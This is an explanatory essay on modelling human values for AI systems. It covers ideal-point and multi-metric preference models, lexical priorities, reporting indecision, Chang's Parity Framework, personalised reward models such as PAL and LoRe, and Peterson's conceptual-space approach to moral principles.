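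A is better than C because it is nearer the ideal point under both metrics. A and B are unranked because A is nearer with a weight of 1 and B is nearer with a weight of 4. A⁺ is better than A but still unranked against B. No single distance could represent these judgements together. Including all the weights between 1 and 4 would not change them, because the difference between two squared distances is linear in the weight, so checking both ends is enough.

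A large enough improvement does settle the comparison. Once A's candour falls below 8.5, A is nearer to the ideal point than B under every weight in the range. The exactness of this boundary is a little odd, since someone unsure about the weights is probably also unsure that they stop at 4.

The range also has to be fairly narrow to be useful. If we admit every positive weight, we can't rank an almost perfect answer at (7.1, 6) above one at (7, 0), which contains no warnings, because with a weight above 3,600 the tiny miss on candour counts for more than the complete lack of caution. So the developer still has to learn something about the user's weights, though a range may be easier to state honestly than a number.

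With several metrics, the model may not determine which answer the assistant should give. It rules out C but doesn't rank A against B. If the assistant treats unranked answers as interchangeable, it could replace A⁺ with B, because neither is better, and then replace B with A for the same reason, even though A is worse than A⁺ under both metrics. A rule against choosing anything worse than an option already given up would prevent this, but the assistant would have to keep track of its past choices.

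The developer could instead combine the metrics. Averaging the two distances gives 10 for A, 9 for B and 11 for C, the same as a single metric with a candour weight of 2.5. Taking the larger distance for each answer gives 16 for A, 9 for B and 17 for C. B is closest under both methods. But both again give each answer a single number, which implies that any answer tied with B would beat it after the slightest improvement.

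Every metric in the set ranks the ideal point best, so the set can represent hard choices only between imperfect options. Someone who thinks two very different lives could each be as good as a life can be, with neither better, would need more than one ideal point.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people can rank every option but have no rate at which they would trade one value for another. Suppose a user wants the assistant to reveal as little private information about other people as possible, and cares about helpfulness only when two answers reveal equally much. James Griffin called this kind of priority "trumping", in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes his weaker notion of "discontinuity", which includes cases where enough of one value outranks any amount of another.

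No continuous distance can represent the user's rule. Each answer can be written as a pair of numbers, the amount of private information it reveals followed by its helpfulness. The user prefers (0, 6) to (0, 5), so (0, 6) must be nearer the ideal. If distance changes continuously, (v, 6) is also nearer than (0, 5) for a small enough positive v. But the user ranks (v, 6) below (0, 5), because it reveals something. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that even a discontinuous distance fails if both quantities can take any value in a range. Each level of privacy would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the levels of helpfulness, and the line cannot fit that many separate stretches.

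If the assistant can only reveal whole items of information, a large weight is enough to enforce an absolute rule against revealing them. Suppose no answer misses the ideal helpfulness by more than 10 points, which adds at most 100 to the squared distance. If v is the number of items revealed, adding 101v² ensures that revealing one more item always outweighs any gain in helpfulness. But the weight no longer enforces an absolute rule once there is risk. A one-in-a-million chance of revealing one item adds only about 0.0001 to the average squared distance, so an assistant that minimised this average would take the risk for a trivial gain in helpfulness. A user whose rule also covered risks would object, but would have to object to nearly every answer, since nearly all of them carry some risk.

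Psychologists have found that many people claim to have such rules. In 1997 Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described protected values, which people say they would not trade for any benefit. People who held them also tended to treat the amount of harm as irrelevant. In experiments that Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital a lot of money. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the child. If he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for taking longer.

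Such refusals often weaken under pressure. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that many people gave up their absolute rules when asked to think of counterexamples, and accepted trade-offs when the harm was small and unlikely compared with the benefit. This suggests that some protected values are really very high weights, or rules people have never tested against hard cases. But giving way to a questioner does not prove the refusal was a mistake, because people can also be talked out of commitments they should have kept.

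A developer who wants to respect a prohibition can remove the forbidden options first and rank the rest by distance from the ideal point. This method still uses the ideal point for most decisions, but it gives no guidance when every available option is forbidden.

In one test, strict priorities seemed to describe AI systems better than they described people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 289 people with several language models on choices between hypothetical patients who needed a kidney. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or frequently, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. People generally gave age priority over drinking, but might still choose the older patient if the younger one drank frequently and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models consistently favoured the younger patient whatever the other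 facts, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the lighter drinker. Because each feature had only two levels, a large enough weight on age or drinking would produce the same choices, so the results do not prove that the models followed an absolute rule.

### Letting people say they are torn

Most methods for learning preferences require people to choose one of two options. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) examine what these forced choices hide if one person judges by several priorities that may conflict (internal pluralism). In their model, each priority supports one option or the other. A standard score keeps only the difference in support between the two options, but Flanigan and Si also keep the total.

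Suppose a person's priorities give one option a weighted support of 0.5 and the other 0.4. The difference is 11% of the total, so if the person is torn whenever the difference is below 25%, they are torn here. Improving the first option so that its support rises to 0.52 increases the difference to only 13%, so the person is still torn. Yet the improved option can clearly beat its original version, because all the support is on one side. This requires a low threshold for indifference, the separate state in which the total support is too weak to matter. Keeping two numbers for each comparison therefore allows the pattern of the small-improvement argument.

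People seem to experience such conflict. Flanigan and Si analysed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney-allocation choices. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult, in 18 of the 20. Some of these signs are weak evidence, since people also hedge and correct themselves when they are fairly sure.

In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) studied norm conflict by giving participants dilemmas about sacrificing one person to help five others. In half of the dilemmas, the sacrifice would save five lives, so the rule against harming an innocent person conflicted with the aim of producing the best outcome. In the other half, the benefit was trivial, so both the rule and the aim counted against the sacrifice. Participants could accept the sacrifice, reject it or skip the decision.

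In one experiment with 1,013 participants, half were told that it was better to answer than to skip, and that people typically skip at most 10% of the time when undecided. The other half were told that it was better to skip than to answer mistakenly, and that people typically skip at least 25% of the time. On the dilemmas with a conflict, the first group skipped about 2% of the time and the second about 13%. But both groups felt more torn on these dilemmas than on the others, by 2.0 and 2.2 points on a seven-point scale. How often people report indecision can therefore depend heavily on the instructions, even when they feel about equally torn.

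In another experiment, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer gave 308 participants the option to skip and required 297 others to choose. Among participants who chose to act in a conflict dilemma, those who had to choose were as likely to feel mainly torn as mainly confident, while those who could skip were 12 percentage points more likely to feel mainly confident than mainly torn. Among participants who chose not to act, that difference was 17 points for those who had to choose and 27 points for those who could skip. The option may not have made anyone more certain, because the most conflicted people may have skipped. Either way, forced choices mix settled views with answers from people who would have preferred not to answer.

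Language models have behaved differently. Dickerson and colleagues asked them to choose which patient in each of 14 pairs should receive a kidney, and repeated the series 60 times for each model. Across all the pairs, 17.31% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.24% and 6.19% of the models' choices. This difference mostly reflects disagreement between people, because a person with firm views would also answer consistently if asked repeatedly. But the models also chose to flip a coin much less often than people did, and only rarely. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are old by late 2026 standards, so newer systems may behave differently.

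Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more from each person. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% for forced choices, and from 45% to 66% when flipping a coin was allowed. The trained models often chose the coin, but usually not in the cases where the person had. When they chose it, the person had made a decision more than 60% of the time, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

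Choosing to flip a coin is also ambiguous. People may do so because the patients seem equally deserving, because they are torn, or because they do not want to be responsible. Researchers could distinguish the first reason from the other two by slightly improving one patient's prospects and checking whether people who chose the coin flip now choose that patient.

Reports of indecision can be useful even if every person has one true set of weights. Flanigan and Si simulated people whose weights on five features determined which of five candidates should receive something. In some simulations, people had to choose even when undecided, and the learner wrongly assumed they always answered as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The losses below are shares of the utility at stake in the learner's later decisions.

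| What people did when undecided | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, but the learner did badly in the worst cases. A developer who checked only average performance could easily miss this.

When the simulated people could report indecision, the learner usually needed far fewer questions. With moderately high thresholds for indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%. It was 1.2% when people always chose and did so exactly as the learner assumed, and 1.8% when the learner discarded undecided answers. Indecision helps because it means the weighted reasons are close to balanced, which rules out many possible weights. Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent made almost no further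 difference.

The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real people might say they are undecided to avoid a tiring question. The effect of instructions in the dilemma experiments is a reason to take this possibility seriously. One version of Flanigan and Si's learner estimated each person's thresholds along with the weights and learned almost as fast. Estimating the thresholds could correct for differences in how readily people admit to being torn, as long as each person's threshold stays fairly constant.

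### Priorities about a whole rule

Flanigan and Si also identify preferences that no number of comparisons between single decisions can reveal, even if the person making them is never torn. Suppose an automated rule will allocate two equally valuable goods, one at a time, between the person's relative and a stranger. The person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1.

| Rule | Equality | Family | Overall |
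|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One to each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equality favours giving the first good to whoever won't get the second, so it doesn't settle who should get the first good if the developer asks about that good alone. If the person gives equal weight to the relative and the stranger getting the second good, the two considerations cancel and only the preference for family is left. The same happens with the second good, so the developer concludes that the relative should get both. That outcome has a value of 0.10, when the person could have had 0.95. Repeating the questions makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

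An ideal point can disappear in the same way. Suppose the person wants the relative to receive 55% of the goods and the stranger 45%, and judges a rule by its squared distance from those shares. The best available rule gives one good to each. If the stranger will get the second good, giving the first to the relative reduces the squared distance from 0.605 to 0.005. If the relative will get the second, giving the first to the stranger reduces it from 0.405 to 0.005. Because the first reduction is larger, a person who averages over the two possibilities answers "the relative" when asked about either good. The spatial model exactly describes this person's view of whole rules, but a developer who fits a score to each single decision will choose a rule far from the ideal.

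These results depend on how people imagine the rest of the rule. If the developer says who will get the other good, the preference for equality becomes visible. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices, though they leave the details to future work.

### Chang's Parity Framework

Chang thinks that AI developers should build hard choices into their systems. She argues that current designs rest on two mistakes about value. The first is to pursue values through measurable stand-ins, and the second is to assume that if two options are comparable, one must be better than, worse than or equally as good as the other. Her example of the first is an algorithm that was meant to find the sickest patients but predicted their medical costs instead. It missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified, because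 they tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker.

Her Parity Framework groups decisions by the values that matter in them and uses a different design for each group. A hiring system for a factory would use judgements about how productive, creative or loyal each candidate is, rather than stand-ins such as where they studied. It could then give one of four results: choose the first candidate, choose the second, flip a coin, or hard choice. In one version, each value has a range of weights, much like the range from 1 to 4 for candour.

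When the system reports a hard choice, people can either commit to one option, which in Chang's view gives it value it did not have before, or drift into one, choosing it for good reasons without standing behind it. If the hiring committee commits to Arun's productivity, the system gives productivity slightly more importance from then on. If the committee drifts, the system records the choice but still treats similar cases as hard.

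Whether a user commits to an answer or drifts into it could affect the assistant's later choices. A beats B only if candour has a weight below 2.25, so a user who commits to A narrows the range of weights from 1–4 to 1–2.25. Suppose the assistant then compares two new answers, P at (7, 4) and Q at (8.2, 6). P's squared distance from the ideal point is 4, and Q's is 1.44 times the candour weight. The old range left them unranked, but Q is nearer throughout the new range, so the assistant would choose Q without asking. If the user had only drifted into A, P and Q would remain a hard choice.

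The order of the cases therefore matters. If the user had met P and Q first and committed to P, the range would have narrowed to weights above about 2.78, and the assistant would have chosen B over A without asking. Chang welcomes this because she thinks human values develop through such commitments. But it gives a lot of influence to whoever decides which cases people see first.

The system also has to distinguish people who have committed to an option from people who have merely drifted into it, and the choice looks the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues similarly could not tell considered changes of mind from fatigue. Asking people whether they committed would help, but they may not know. Chang adds that even a perfect prediction of a commitment could not replace it, because only a real commitment creates the new value. Someone who does not believe that commitment creates value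 has no reason to accept this, and could treat the committee's answer as ordinary information about its preferences.

Chang's case against stand-ins seems weaker than her case for hard choices. The system would learn that Arun is productive from people's judgements, and if those judgements are biased, so is its information. Chang replies that the system processes what the judgement is about, not the fact that someone made it, but this distinction does not make the judgement more accurate. Expert ratings may well track productivity better than medical costs tracked illness, but developers would have to check this in each case.

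Chang accepts that a fourth result could still be useful if hard choices turned out to be something other than parity, though commitment and drift would then be harder to justify. The kidney study suggests that the main practical problem is reporting a hard choice in the right cases. Chang describes the framework as work in progress, with the philosopher Kit Fine developing the mathematics and engineers building versions of it, and admits that the difficulties are very great. She published an earlier sketch in a 2023 essay, *Human in the Loop!*.

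She also accepts that a system that keeps stopping for human decisions may be too slow for some uses, and suggests that AI may not be suitable for areas full of hard choices anyway. That is plausible for foster care or prison sentences. The need to stop is a more serious limitation for an assistant that answers millions of questions a day, because even a small share of hard choices would be too many to refer to a committee.

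Her account also changes what counts as an error. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein compare good judgement to hitting a bullseye and treat unwanted variation between judges as noise. Chang replies that a hard case may have several bullseyes, so two judges who give different prison sentences may both have chosen well. Even then, if two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances, the one who spends longer in prison can reasonably complain of unequal treatment. Flanigan and Si class equal treatment among the priorities that concern a whole rule, so a system that looked at each prison sentence separately could miss the problem.

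## How do AI reward models use ideal points, and how well do they work?

Developers train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which requires a score for each answer but doesn't specify how to compute it. Some researchers use the answer's distance from a user's ideal point. Several more recent reward models use a weighted sum of features, which is related to that distance even though the two look different.

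### How PAL scores an answer

Chen and colleagues designed PAL for groups of people whose preferences differ. One of its two versions, PAL-A, measures distance from an ideal point.

1. A large pretrained model turns the prompt and each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or an image.
2. A map, often a small neural network, turns each embedding into a position in a new space. All users share this map, which represents a common sense of which answers are alike.
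3. The model has K prototypes, which are the ideal points of imaginary typical users. Each real user has K weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The user's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes, and it goes through the same map as the answers.
4. An answer's score is its squared distance from the user's ideal point, so lower is better.
5. Training adjusts the map, the prototypes and everyone's weights together until differences in squared distance predict the users' recorded choices as well as possible.

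Suppose the axes are candour and caution, and the prototypes are the ideal points of our three earlier users, at (7, 6), (5, 4) and (8, 3). A new user with weights of ½, ½ and 0 has an ideal point at (6, 5). The squared distances from that point are 10 to answer A at (9, 6), 5 to B at (7, 3) and 1 to C at (5, 5). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this user prefers C to B about 98% of the time.

To add a user, the developer keeps the map and the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights, which takes few comparisons. But every weighted average of the three prototypes lies inside the triangle they form, so the model cannot represent someone whose ideal point is at (2, 9), however many comparisons that person makes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a system could keep learning prototypes as new users arrive.

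With only one prototype, PAL-A assumes almost nothing about preferences, because a flexible enough map can turn any reward model into an ideal-point model. Given any set of scores r(x) and a number R at least as large as all of them, we can place each answer on a line at √(R − r(x)), with the ideal point at 0. The negative squared distance is then r(x) − R, which differs from the original score only by a constant, so every predicted choice stays the same. For example, if R = 100, answers with scores of 96, 91 and 95 are 2, 3 and about 2.24 units from the ideal. If R = 200, the same answers are all more than 10 units away. An ideal point in a learned space is therefore informative only if the map is simple or if people with different preferences have to share it.

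### Learning the metric from many people

A developer who starts with meaningful axes still has to find the metric. In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport worked on learning a metric and an ideal point for a single user, because the usual straight-line distance allows no interaction between features. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) later showed in *One for All* how to learn one metric for a whole group and an ideal point for each member.

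Let M be a table of numbers that contains the weight on each axis and the cross terms between axes, and let u be a user's ideal point. The squared distance of an option x from u is

(x − u)ᵀM(x − u) = xᵀMx + vᵀx + constant, where v = −2Mu

The constant is the same for every option, so it cancels when a user compares two of them. The first term depends on the metric but not on the user. Only the second term is personal, and it is a weighted sum of the option's features. For the user with an ideal point at (7, 6) and equal weights, the squared distance is

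candour² + caution² − 14 × candour − 12 × caution + 85

For a user with an ideal point at (5, 4), the coefficients are −10 and −8 instead of −14 and −12, and the constant is different. So when people share a metric, their preferences differ only in a direction. Combined with the squared terms, which are the same for everyone, each person's direction produces a peak at their ideal point.

Rewriting the formula this way also makes M and u easier to learn. The original formula multiplies these two unknowns together, while the new one is linear in M and v, so a standard method can find the best fit. The developer can then work out u from v.

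With d features, M contains d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers and each ideal point contains d. For 100 features, M has 5,050 unknowns and each ideal point has 100, so a single user would have to make at least 5,150 comparisons. If 1,000 users share M, the minimum is about 105 each. These minimums apply when users report exactly how much closer one option is to their ideal point than the other. Ordinary choices are noisy and show only which option a user prefers, so they require more comparisons. But if there are enough users, the number per user still grows roughly in proportion to d rather than d².

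Canal and colleagues tested the method on the colour preferences of 48 people, who had compared every pair of 37 colours. The axes were lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow, scaled so that equal distances would look equally different. A learned metric predicted preferences much better than ordinary distance on this scale, and it gave lightness by far the most weight. An accurate measure of how similar options look can therefore fail to capture how similarly people value them.

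Learning a separate metric for each person predicted choices even better when there were many comparisons, while a shared metric did slightly better with fewer than 20 per person. So people may weigh features differently even when judging colours, and they probably differ more when judging values. A shared metric can then give a misleading ideal point. For example, a user with an ideal point at (7, 6) who gives candour four times the weight of caution ranks the three answers B, A, C. An ideal point at (8, 3) with equal weights produces the same ranking. A developer who assumed equal weights could therefore place the user's ideal level of caution at 3 instead of 6.

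Prototypes reduce the number of comparisons further. Chen and colleagues show that PAL-A with a linear map solves the same problem as Canal and colleagues, except that each person's ideal point is a mixture of prototypes. They prove that the comparisons needed per person then grow with the number of prototypes rather than the number of features. The simplest form of this guarantee assumes that the training data includes at least roughly as many people as the square of the number of features. For an embedding of 768 numbers, one of the sizes they use, that is about 590,000 people. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so the method can work with far fewer people, but the theorem does not explain why it worked in an experiment with ten.

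### Distance and direction

PAL-B, the other version, scores an answer by the inner product f(x)·z, the sum of the products of the two vectors' coordinates. Here f(x) is the answer's position in the learned space, and z is the user's direction for that prompt, a weighted average of K prototype directions. An inner product alone would reward an answer for lying further in the user's direction, but PAL-B scales every f(x) to length one, so for a given user and prompt, a higher score means the answer is closer to z.

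For any answer x,

‖f(x) − z‖² = ‖f(x)‖² + ‖z‖² − 2 f(x)·z

If ‖f(x)‖ = 1 for every answer, the right-hand side becomes 1 + ‖z‖² − 2 f(x)·z. For a given user and prompt, ‖z‖ is the same for every answer, so the difference between two answers' squared distances is −2 times the difference between their inner products. Ranking answers from nearest to farthest from z therefore gives the same order as ranking them from largest to smallest inner product. The answers all lie on a unit sphere, and the best possible answer is the point on it in the direction of z. If f(x) were not scaled to length 1, the inner product would have no such peak.

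But scaling removes information about amounts and keeps only proportions. Here are the results for the three answers and a fourth at (10, 10), for a user whose ideal point is (7, 6).

| Answer | Squared distance | Inner product with (7, 6) | Squared distance after scaling everything to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 6) | 4 | 99 | 0.015 |
| B (7, 3) | 9 | 67 | 0.092 |
| C (5, 5) | 5 | 65 | 0.006 |
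| (10, 10) | 25 | 130 | 0.006 |

A is the best answer by distance, and (10, 10) is the worst. By inner product, (10, 10) is the best because it has the most of both features. After scaling, C and (10, 10) tie for first place because each has equal amounts of candour and caution. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a learned map can represent an amount as a direction, so scaling may lose little information in practice. But it does lose information when the axes already measure amounts, as they do here.

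The two versions also treat mixed tastes differently. Suppose one prototype represents a preference for long summaries, the other represents a preference for short ones, and a user has a weight of ½ on each. With a linear map, PAL-A predicts that this user prefers medium-length summaries. In PAL-B, if the two prototype directions are exactly opposite, they cancel, so z is zero and the model predicts that the user doesn't care about length. Only comparisons that include medium-length summaries can show which prediction is right.

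### Images and summaries

Chen and colleagues tested both versions of PAL on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of people's choices between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. On its first release, PAL-B predicted 71.1% of choices, PAL-A 69.3%, and PickScore, a model specialised for this task, 71.9%. PickScore has nearly a billion parameters, while PAL trained only 6 to 8 million on top of an existing image model. That image model predicted 59.2% of choices by itself. PAL-B and PickScore, both trained on the first release, were also tested on 7,804 newer comparisons that were not in PickScore's training data. PAL-B predicted 70.0% of these and PickScore 68.0%.

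PAL's accuracy is impressive for its size, but it is not evidence for ideal points. Chen and colleagues used a single prototype, so every user had the same preferences in the model, and any single reward function can be rewritten as a distance. PAL-B, which uses an inner product, was more accurate than PAL-A, which uses a distance, but the two also handle the prompt differently. PAL-B lets the ideal change with the prompt, whereas PAL-A keeps it fixed and relies on the map to take the prompt into account. Either difference could explain PAL-B's higher accuracy.

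Pick-a-Pic is also a poor test of personal differences. Users disagreed on only 701 (5.6%) of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one of them had judged. Chen and colleagues attribute this agreement to the instructions, which told users what to look for in an image. Disagreement between users therefore probably explains little of the models' error rate of nearly 30%.

The experiment on summaries of Reddit posts involves people who disagree, but researchers assigned their preferences. The data came from ten people who had compared many summaries. A previous team had divided them into a majority that always preferred the longer summary and a minority that always preferred the shorter one, and replaced their real choices to match. Chen and colleagues then created 31 new users in the same way. The table shows how often each model predicted the assigned choice. PAL used 10 comparisons from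 each new user.

| Model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, an earlier personalised method | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL-A | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL has a large advantage over P-DPO with new users partly because P-DPO treats every new user as an average one and so ignores the 10 comparisons from each of them. The results also provide little evidence about whether people have ideal points, because every preference in the data was monotone, and nobody wanted a summary of medium length. PAL-A had trouble with new users even with these monotone preferences, and using 100 comparisons from each of them instead of 10 raised its accuracy only to 74.4%.

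The choice of embedding could matter more than the choice between distance and direction. In a smaller version of PAL-A that did not train the language model, switching to a different language model raised accuracy for known users from 52.9%, barely better than guessing, to 73.0%. The users, the prototypes and the scoring formula stayed the same. A poor fit may therefore mean that the embedding lacks the relevant features, not that the preferences have no ideal point.

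PAL finds ideal points when they exist. In a simulation with three groups of people, each with its own ideal point, it predicted 72.2% of choices with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. In another test, Chen and colleagues added red or blue filters to images and assigned half the users a preference for each colour. PAL-B predicted 95.2% of their choices, compared with 75.4% for a model that treated everyone alike.

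All of these tests concern tastes, many of them artificial, and predicting tastes accurately does not show that moral values have the same form. Someone may prefer images close to a favourite style and still refuse to trade another person's privacy for any amount of helpfulness. Chen and colleagues also focus on predicting choices, so their tests show little about how an assistant trained on the scores would behave.

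### Personalised models with reward features

Four reward models from 2025 also combine a large shared part with a few numbers for each user, but use a weighted sum instead of a distance. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the basic design. A network that all users share turns each prompt and answer into a short list of reward features, and each user has one weight per feature. The score is

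r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

where the φs are the features and the ws are the user's weights. The shared part has far more parameters than the personal part, so the model can learn it from many people and then adapt to a new user with little data.

The other three models differ mainly in how they choose the features and learn the weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) first learns the features and then estimates a new user's weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. To save the user's time, it chooses each new pair of answers so that the user's choice reduces the uncertainty about those weights the most. In *LoRe* (2025), the features are themselves reward functions, and each user's weights are non-negative and add up to 1, as in PAL. *FaST* (2025) first discovers features of the answers and builds a fixed scorer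 for each. It then learns only the user's weights, using the answers the user picks in a questionnaire.

With rich enough features, these formulas can represent an ideal point even though none of them contains one. Suppose the features are candour, caution and the sum of their squares. Weights of 14, 12 and −1 give exactly the ranking of the user with an ideal point at (7, 6). If the third weight is −0.1 instead, the peak moves to (70, 60), far outside the 10-point scales, so the user always wants more of both. With a third weight of +1, the preferences have no peak. A developer who includes squared features can therefore learn from the comparisons whether a peak exists.

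Mixing reward functions, as LoRe does, is also closely related to mixing ideal points, as PAL does. If each reward function is minus the squared distance from a prototype, their weighted average ranks answers the same way as distance from the prototypes' average, taken with the same weights. For a user with equal weights on (7, 6) and (5, 4), averaging the squared distances gives 12, 7 and 3 for A, B and C. The squared distances from the average prototype, (6, 5), are 10, 5 and 1. Each is smaller by 2, so no comparison between answers changes. PAL-A with a linear map is therefore a special case of mixing reward functions.

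Models can also use nonlinear features other than squares. *Representer Theorems for Metric and Preference Learning* develops a nonlinear method for learning a metric and preferences together, and this method clearly outperforms plain ideal-point models at predicting real rankings. The result suggests that straight-line distance on the original features is often too simple, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences have a single peak.

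### Linear and curved scores on moral choices

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison, which includes moral choices, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. For each person, they fitted a linear score and a quadratic score, which adds a squared term for every feature and so can peak within a feature's range. They tested both on choices left out of the fitting. People chose which patient should receive a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, which of two groups to save in the trolley problems of the Moral Machine experiment, and which of two AI answers was better.

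| Choices | People | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic | People the squared terms helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 77 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 56 |
| Donated food | 19 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 3 |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1 |
| AI answers | 2,387 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 1,079 |

The squared terms clearly improved predictions only for the kidney choices. When people saw the same pair of patients again, they changed their answer 6.9% of the time, so no model of a consistent person could predict more than 93.1% of those repeated choices. The quadratic score was 92.5% accurate and the linear score 89.9%. But a squared term can describe diminishing returns as well as an ideal point, so the improvement need not mean that anyone had an ideal point. Diminishing returns are the more natural explanation for a feature such as years of life gained, since few people would think a patient could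 gain too many.

For AI answers, the quadratic score was right more often than the linear score but did slightly worse on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. The features in that test came from a language model's embeddings, so they were already nonlinear functions of the text. The Moral Machine result is weak evidence about the shape of preferences, because even the linear score had a log loss of 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every choice a probability of 50%.

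The quadratic score was also at a disadvantage because it had to learn twice as many weights from the same choices. In the food data, the model had to estimate 14 weights from each person's 45 choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that the quadratic scores overfitted, meaning that they fitted chance patterns in each person's data. A fairer test of ideal points would give everyone the same weights on the squared terms, as Canal and colleagues do, and let only the linear weights vary. This would add seven weights for the whole group instead of seven for each person.

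Using the simpler score seems to lose little welfare on ordinary choices. If the quadratic scores were correct, a system that used linear ones to maximize total welfare would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of the achievable welfare, depending on the data. These figures are for choices like those people had already made, and may not hold if the system could create much more extreme options, where a linear score keeps rising and a peaked one falls.

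### Ideals that move with the questions

Even if a person's score is linear, some behaviour is best for that person. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a system's behaviour by its impact, which is how much more of each feature it delivers, on average, than random choice would. They show that, ignoring ties, a person's ideal impact is a corner of the set of achievable impacts. That set depends on the questions the system receives, so the ideal can move when the questions change, even if the person's values stay the same.

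Suppose an assistant chooses between a franker and a more guarded answer to each question. For half of the questions, the franker answer has 4 more points of candour and 2 fewer of caution. For the other half, it has 2 more points of candour and 4 fewer of caution. An assistant that always chooses the franker answer has an impact of (1.5, −1.5), half the average difference between the answers. If it chooses the franker answer to the first kind of question and the more guarded answer to the second, its impact is (0.5, 0.5).

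These impacts can be plotted with candour on the horizontal axis and caution on the vertical axis. The other two policies have the opposite impacts, at (−1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). The four points are the corners of a long, thin parallelogram that slopes down to the right and contains every impact the assistant can achieve by mixing the policies. Someone who values candour and caution equally wants the largest possible sum of the two, which is at the upper right corner, (0.5, 0.5). Anyone who values one of them up to twice as much as the other has the same ideal, so people with quite different values can share an ideal impact. But the ideal jumps to (1.5, −1.5) once someone values candour more than twice as much as caution, so people with nearly identical values can have ideals that are far apart.

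Suppose the second kind of question changes, so that the franker answer has 4 more points of candour and 3 fewer of caution. The person who values both equally now wants the franker answer every time, because the gain in candour always exceeds the loss of caution. Their ideal impact moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (2, −1.25), and the assistant can no longer reach the old ideal. If the developer had stored the old ideal as the target, the closest the assistant could get would be (0.2, 0.1), which is worth 0.3 to the person, compared with 0.75 for the new ideal.

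If the person's preferences have a peak, such as at (7, 6), their ideal answer does not depend on the questions. Their ideal impact still does, because few questions will offer an answer at exactly that point. Wojtowicz and colleagues can include such a person by treating the squared features as extra features, which makes the ideal a corner in a space with more dimensions. The developer should store the weights for a person with linear preferences, and the ideal answer and the metric for a person with a peak. In either case, the developer has to work out the best behaviour again whenever the mix of questions changes, which requires knowing roughly what people will ask.

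## How is the distance between an AI system's values and human values measured?

Reward models predict which answers people will prefer, but they don't measure how far a finished system's values are from those of the people it serves. To measure that distance, researchers have to place the system and the people in the same space and choose a reference point there. The philosopher Martin Peterson chooses several reference points, none of which is an ideal point.

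### Regions around paradigm cases

Peterson builds on the theory of conceptual spaces, which Peter Gärdenfors developed to explain how people classify things. Children who know a few typical birds and fish can classify a penguin as a bird because it is more similar to a crow than to a typical fish. The concept "bird" is then the region of the space containing everything more similar to typical birds than to typical examples of any other concept.

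In *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), Peterson treats moral principles in the same way. The points in his space are cases, which are situations where somebody has to choose, rather than the options they choose between. Each principle has a paradigm case, where it clearly applies. It also applies to every other case that is nearer to its own paradigm case than to any other principle's. If c_p is the paradigm case of principle p and d is the distance between two cases, the region of p contains every case x for which

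d(x, c_p) < d(x, c_q) for every other principle q

Mathematicians call such a division of space a Voronoi tessellation.

Peterson uses five principles for technology: cost–benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Suppose we rate cases from 0 to 10 on how uncertain the consequences are and how much people's freedom is at stake. The paradigm case for cost–benefit, a choice between improvements to a car's design, is at (1, 1). The one for precaution is at (7, 2), and the one for autonomy, China's internet censorship, is at (2, 7). Now suppose a city is deciding whether to let an AI system run its traffic lights, and this case is at (4, 3). Its squared distances are 13 to cost–benefit, 10 to precaution and 20 to autonomy. Precaution is closest, so it applies and the other principles have no weight.

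As Shea (2019) explains in *Martin Peterson. The Ethics of Technology*, Peterson also allows a principle to have several paradigm cases. If the cost–benefit principle had a second paradigm case at (3, 1), the squared distance between that case and the traffic case would be only 5. The cost–benefit principle would then apply under one way of drawing the map, and the precautionary principle under the other. Peterson holds that where regions overlap like this, an action can be both right and wrong to some degree.

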